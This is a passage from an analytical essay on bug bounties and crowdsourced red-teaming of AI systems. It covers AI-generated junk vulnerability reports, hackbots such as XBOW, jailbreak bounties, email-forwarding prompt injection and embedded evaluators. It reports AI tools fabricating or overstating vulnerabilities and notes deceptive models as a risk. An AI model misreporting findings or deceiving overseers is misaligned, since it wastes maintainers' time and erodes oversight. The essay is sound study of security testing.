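A later change at Google supports the managers' view. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for vulnerabilities in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, compares the following six months with the previous year and a half. Vulnerabilities found each month rose by about 37%, but statistical tests did not firmly link that rise to the rewards. Findings that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional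 roughly tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Google's programmes with unchanged rewards showed no comparable increase, which makes the higher rewards a likely cause.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after rewards rose, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and researchers who already took part turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that extra money matters much more to professionals, who treat bug hunting as a serious source of income, than to people who report a bug they come across while using a product.

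A bounty may therefore be useful mainly for reaching a few exceptional people. Sridhar and Ng cite figures in which the top 7% of hackers accounted for nearly 40% of valid reports. The AI exercises look similar. Four teams won Anthropic's public challenge, and four of the 21 researchers in Snap's harder round succeeded. A company could use a bounty to identify the best hackers and then hire them, as Uber set out to do in 2016. Maillart and colleagues argue against doing this routinely, because each person soon finds fewer new bugs in the same software, and because researchers who don't expect a job offer may stop taking part.

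It is harder to say whether a bounty is cheaper than more staff. Sridhar and Ng cite an earlier estimate that a public programme costs $85,000 a year on average, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain. The estimate leaves out platform subscriptions, programme management and sifting reports. Sifting can take considerable work, since public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. These studies also concern software bounties, so they don't test the mix of fixed fees and rewards that HackerOne recommends for AI.

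### What an internal team can do

Microsoft's experience shows how much a developer can find with its own staff. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's AI red team, founded in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team's findings ranged from gender stereotypes in an image generator to an old software component that exposed a video-processing service to attack. The team also worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to study how chatbots respond to people in distress.

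An internal team has some advantages over a short public contest. Microsoft's staff tested the company's Phi-3 models over several rounds, with developers improving the models between rounds. The staff also built software to generate and score large numbers of attacks, which helps them estimate how often a failure happens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's team has called in subject experts when neither its staff nor a language model could judge an answer, particularly in fields such as medicine. The team tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and says that testing across cultures needs people from many backgrounds. It lists as an open question whether red-teaming projects with wider participation could provide them. This supports Prins's case for diversity, but the paper describes only what Microsoft's team found, so it can't show what a crowd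 would have added.

HackerOne's 2024 survey, in which 68% of security professionals favoured external review, is also inconclusive because it measured opinions rather than how many flaws external reviewers and internal teams find. The research firm Opinion Matters ran the survey in the US and Europe. HackerOne didn't say how many respondents had ever commissioned an external review or compared its results with those of their own staff.

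In a direct test, an internal team and a crowd would get the same version of an AI system, the same information and the same total budget, including the cost of checking reports. Reviewers who didn't know which group had sent each report would count the distinct flaws and rate their severity. Adding a third group of hired consultants would show whether any advantage came from the bounty or from bringing in new people. A developer could run a cheaper version by making a dated list of the flaws its staff know about before a bounty opens, then marking each valid report as known or new.

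## What are the limits, and do AI bug hunters weaken the case?

Prins himself has named one limit of crowdsourced testing. In his 2025 review of the hackbots' first five months, he warned that researchers were submitting vulnerabilities that a language model had made up, and that these reports are hard to tell from genuine ones. Such a report takes almost no effort to write, but somebody has to follow its steps to find out that they don't work, which delays work on genuine reports.

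Prins suggested that companies do three things. They should invest in validation to separate real vulnerabilities from invented ones. They should rethink bans on "automated testing" and judge each report by its quality, whether a person or a machine produced it. And they should keep their reward tables up to date, because hackbots were getting better at finding minor flaws and a company should pay most for what matters most to it. The validation tool he recommended, Hai Insight Agent, is HackerOne's own product.

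### The flood of 2026

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's paid bounty on 1 February 2026 after months of junk reports, and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he called the change of platform a mistake and reversed it, but he didn't bring back the rewards. The junk reports then stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports after the return to HackerOne in March came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI help. When asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, said the project had changed nothing and attributed the difference to changes in tooling.

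This supports Prins's advice to ignore a report's origin, since a ban on AI would now exclude nearly everything curl receives. It fits less well with his claim that payment is what attracts people and directs their effort, because outsiders doubled their output for a project that had stopped paying them. They could still earn a reputation on HackerOne, and many may have been trying out new tools.

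Even better reports take work to handle. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record. He later reviewed 45 findings from an AI tool and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and about 11% as vulnerabilities. He thought the findings were high quality but the tool was "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

People from more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg they had seen the same improvement, but some paid programmes did not. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, most of them false or poor. In the same article, Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, said even seasoned researchers were "sometimes getting led on by the agents".

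Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, had offered up to $10,000 for reporting a vulnerability. On 21 April 2026 it announced on its policy page that it had discontinued the rewards. A day later it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended", blaming a large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. It now accepts only issues that researchers have reproduced themselves and can prove with screenshots. Nextcloud ran its bounty on HackerOne and had already asked HackerOne for help, so whatever validation HackerOne could offer by April wasn't enough.

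In October, Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty, again because of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Intel's bounty, which paid up to $100,000 per flaw, appears to have stopped in September. Downing (2026), in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, found no stated reason, so it would be a mistake to attribute the suspension to AI.

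HackerOne paused one of its own bounties, the Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund. The programme had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software. It stopped accepting submissions at the end of March 2026, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI is speeding up discovery and has upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. It didn't complain of false reports. The programme had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs. This problem differs from the one Prins described, and validation doesn't solve it, because a valid report still adds to the backlog.

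There is no sign that HackerOne cut bounties across its platform, where customers set the rewards. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, reports payouts of more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. She also reports that customers now fix critical vulnerabilities about 70% faster, but that their backlog of unfixed ones has grown.

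### Paying for quality

GitHub's response follows Prins's advice on rewards fairly closely. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), from 27 July 2026 GitHub paid the public $10,000 for a critical vulnerability, where it had previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more. It cut rewards for all less severe vulnerabilities by at least half. An invitation-only group still gets $30,000 or more, and researchers can qualify for it with anything from one critical finding to seven minor ones. People without a good record on HackerOne may send up to four reports while they establish one. GitHub (2026) says this is enough for a newcomer with a genuine finding.

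HackerOne has moved in the same direction. Sprague says its triage now favours researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original findings, and admits that everyone else waits longer. These are sensible ways to ration reviewers' attention, but they make it harder for an unknown researcher with an important finding to get a hearing. Lower public rewards may also drive away good reports. In *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, published on HackerOne's site, Williams writes that programmes that cut payouts receive fewer valid findings and fewer severe ones.

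Elastic, a search software company, has tried to automate the checking instead. Its paper *Agents vs. agents* reports that the company's HackerOne bounty received more than 1,390 submissions in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so handling them all by hand would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

Elastic's system uses Anthropic's Claude to work out who could realistically carry out a reported attack and whether that person already has the same access legitimately. A separate review assesses the report independently, then reads and challenges the first analysis. If the claim still looks plausible, the system runs the researcher's steps on a machine that destroys itself after 30 minutes. A person makes the final decision. Checking a typical report costs about $2.

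Elastic's system agreed with past human decisions in 85% of 764 test cases. But most reports to Elastic are invalid, so a program that rejected every report would also agree with the engineers more often than not. Elastic doesn't say how many real vulnerabilities the system would reject, which matters more, though it does say that an earlier version was too strict about one common type. HackerOne's AI screens the reports first, and Elastic's system still rejects about 70% of those it analyses. Prins's validation remedy therefore seems to work best when a customer adds its own knowledge of its product.

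### Would AI flaws bring the same flood?

Nearly all this evidence comes from ordinary software. HackerOne counted 210% more valid reports of AI vulnerabilities in 2025 than the year before, but Williams doesn't say how many invalid ones it received, so we can't tell whether AI programmes get the same proportion of invalid reports.

AI developers may find it easier to check whether a report is real, because a report about a chatbot usually consists of a prompt and a reply, and a developer that keeps logs can look up whether the exchange took place. Deciding whether the reply matters is harder. Elastic could list which apparent vulnerabilities are really features, and its test machines often gave a yes or no. A chatbot's answers vary and depend on context, so it is harder to write such a list or get a clear test result. Fact-checking also wouldn't stop a flood of real but repetitive reports.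 Anyone can use a language model to write thousands of jailbreaks, and many may work, but each may tell the developer nothing new. The DEF CON judges had a small version of this problem in 2024, when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks after one day.

A developer can protect its reviewers by demanding stronger proof, as OpenAI does when it asks for attacks that succeed at least half the time. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, objects that this standard is far too strict for the worst dangers, because a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once. It adds that OpenAI's public safety bounty had paid for only six findings. The author thinks this is most likely because the systems are already fairly robust, but can't rule out that few people know about the bounty or that OpenAI accepts too little.

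### XBOW and its successors

Better filters might be enough to deal with the false reports AI brings, but hackbots that find real vulnerabilities raise the more basic question of why a company should pay a crowd at all.

In mid-2025 an AI system called XBOW, from a start-up of the same name, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. People at the company chose its targets and checked its findings before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules require. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Prins said that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, and that XBOW's score reflected mostly minor and moderate flaws. He thought an AI would miss loopholes in a workflow, which only someone who understands what the business meant to allow can recognise. He also worried that a lone hackbot, like a lone penetration tester, would leave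 gaps.

HackerOne's figures for 2025 mostly support his view. Hackbots submitted more than 1,100 reports and nearly half were valid, but 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting, a familiar flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that these tools find flaws that are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Some earlier evidence pointed the other way. In Prins's own February post, XBOW reported that 20 of its 65 recent findings were critical. Its founder, Oege de Moor, also disputed the idea that it found only simple bugs.

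By mid-2026 the judgement about impact looked out of date. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, runs both a bug bounty and its own AI researcher, PRISM. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* reports that PRISM produced 88 published vulnerabilities in 30 days, more than any human researcher in the programme. The whole bounty had averaged about 270 a month over its three years. Wordfence doesn't say how serious PRISM's findings were, so those findings alone show only more volume. But the same post describes a flaw in WordPress's core code, found with AI assistance within 10 hours, that let an attacker run commands on a site's server. It was the first flaw of its kind in a decade, and it plainly had business impact.

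In February 2025 Prins also wrote that hackbots lacked the understanding to "exploit a vulnerability end-to-end". Just over a year later, according to Computing, the UK's AI Security Institute watched Anthropic's Mythos model complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without help. Sprague now concedes that the best models independently find vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks.

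Only the part of Prins's claim about workflows remains. In a November 2026 interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Sprague gave the example of a refund process that somebody can abuse. She cited a HackerOne survey in which 72% of researchers named flaws in business logic as their fastest-growing category. The survey shows where people have gone to look for work, but it doesn't show that a model given a description of the business would fail to find such flaws. Sprague declined to say how long the human advantage will last.

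Prins could reply that a bounty is a good way to buy the work of hackbots, because their operators compete and the customer pays only for results. In 2025 XBOW earned less in bounties than it cost to run, so its investors were in effect subsidising HackerOne's customers. But a company can also run a model on its own code before release. A reader commenting on Stenberg's post credits Mozilla with removing 271 defects from Firefox this way, and another quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen none that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found. If internal teams can do that, outsiders will have fewer bugs left to find, and those will be harder. Sprague expects routine findings to pay less for this reason.

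Hackbots probably threaten some kinds of crowdsourced AI testing more than others. An attack that tricks an assistant into forwarding somebody's email either works or doesn't, so a hackbot can check its own success. It is much harder for a program to confirm whether a picture would disturb a child or whether medical advice is dangerously wrong, so people from varied backgrounds should remain valuable for longer in testing of that kind.

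### The same models, the same blind spots

Sprague defends the crowd mainly for its independence, which is Prins's argument about diversity applied to machines. She argues that if everyone hunts for bugs with the same few models, everyone will have the same blind spots, and attackers will look for them. She says that running one model a hundred times gives "variations of one kind", whereas thousands of researchers have starting points that no model shares.

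The crowd, however, uses the same models. More than two-thirds of the researchers HackerOne surveyed in 2025 used AI or automation tools. At curl, Stenberg sees very detailed duplicate reports that he doesn't believe people could have written independently. So a thousand participants in a bounty may bring far fewer than a thousand points of view. Sprague herself told Zorz that adding models doesn't necessarily add variety, but she didn't say how much variety remains among people who rely on them.

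The WordPress discovery gives some reason for optimism. A researcher adapted for security work a prompt that had produced a breakthrough in mathematics, and Wordfence credits that idea more than a powerful new model. So people can get different results from similar tools if they use them differently. HackerOne could test how often this happens by publishing the share of duplicate reports before and after AI tools became common.

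### What a crowd is allowed to see

Even a varied crowd can only test what a developer gives it access to. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes an OpenAI bounty of $25,000 for a jailbreak that gets past all five of its questions on biological risks. The bounty covered one model in one desktop program and lasted about three months. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for similar work, and one of its earlier bounties was open for only about a week. Both companies select their participants, look for relevant experience, and require secrecy.

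There are good reasons for secrecy when a successful test extracts instructions for a biological weapon. But these rules exclude the people from surprising backgrounds whom Prins praises, and Snap's exercise showed that testers with little knowledge of AI can get past filters. The essay suggests letting unknown applicants prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. Confidentiality also means the public learns of the findings only if the developer chooses to publish them.

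A bounty also usually comes late in development, when the product is finished or nearly finished. Participants see it only from the outside, so they can't examine how the developer trained it or how staff use it internally. Access can also shrink. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in September that Anthropic had paused external safety testing.

The following month, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It said six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but can't block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*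 (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators are better placed than a crowd to investigate the dangers that Prins's case leaves out, such as a model that deceives its overseers over a long task. When they suspect a problem, they can ask the people who built the system, which nobody can do from a chat window. But there are few of them, and the developer selects them. METR works inside both companies, so if its methods miss a problem, both may well miss it.
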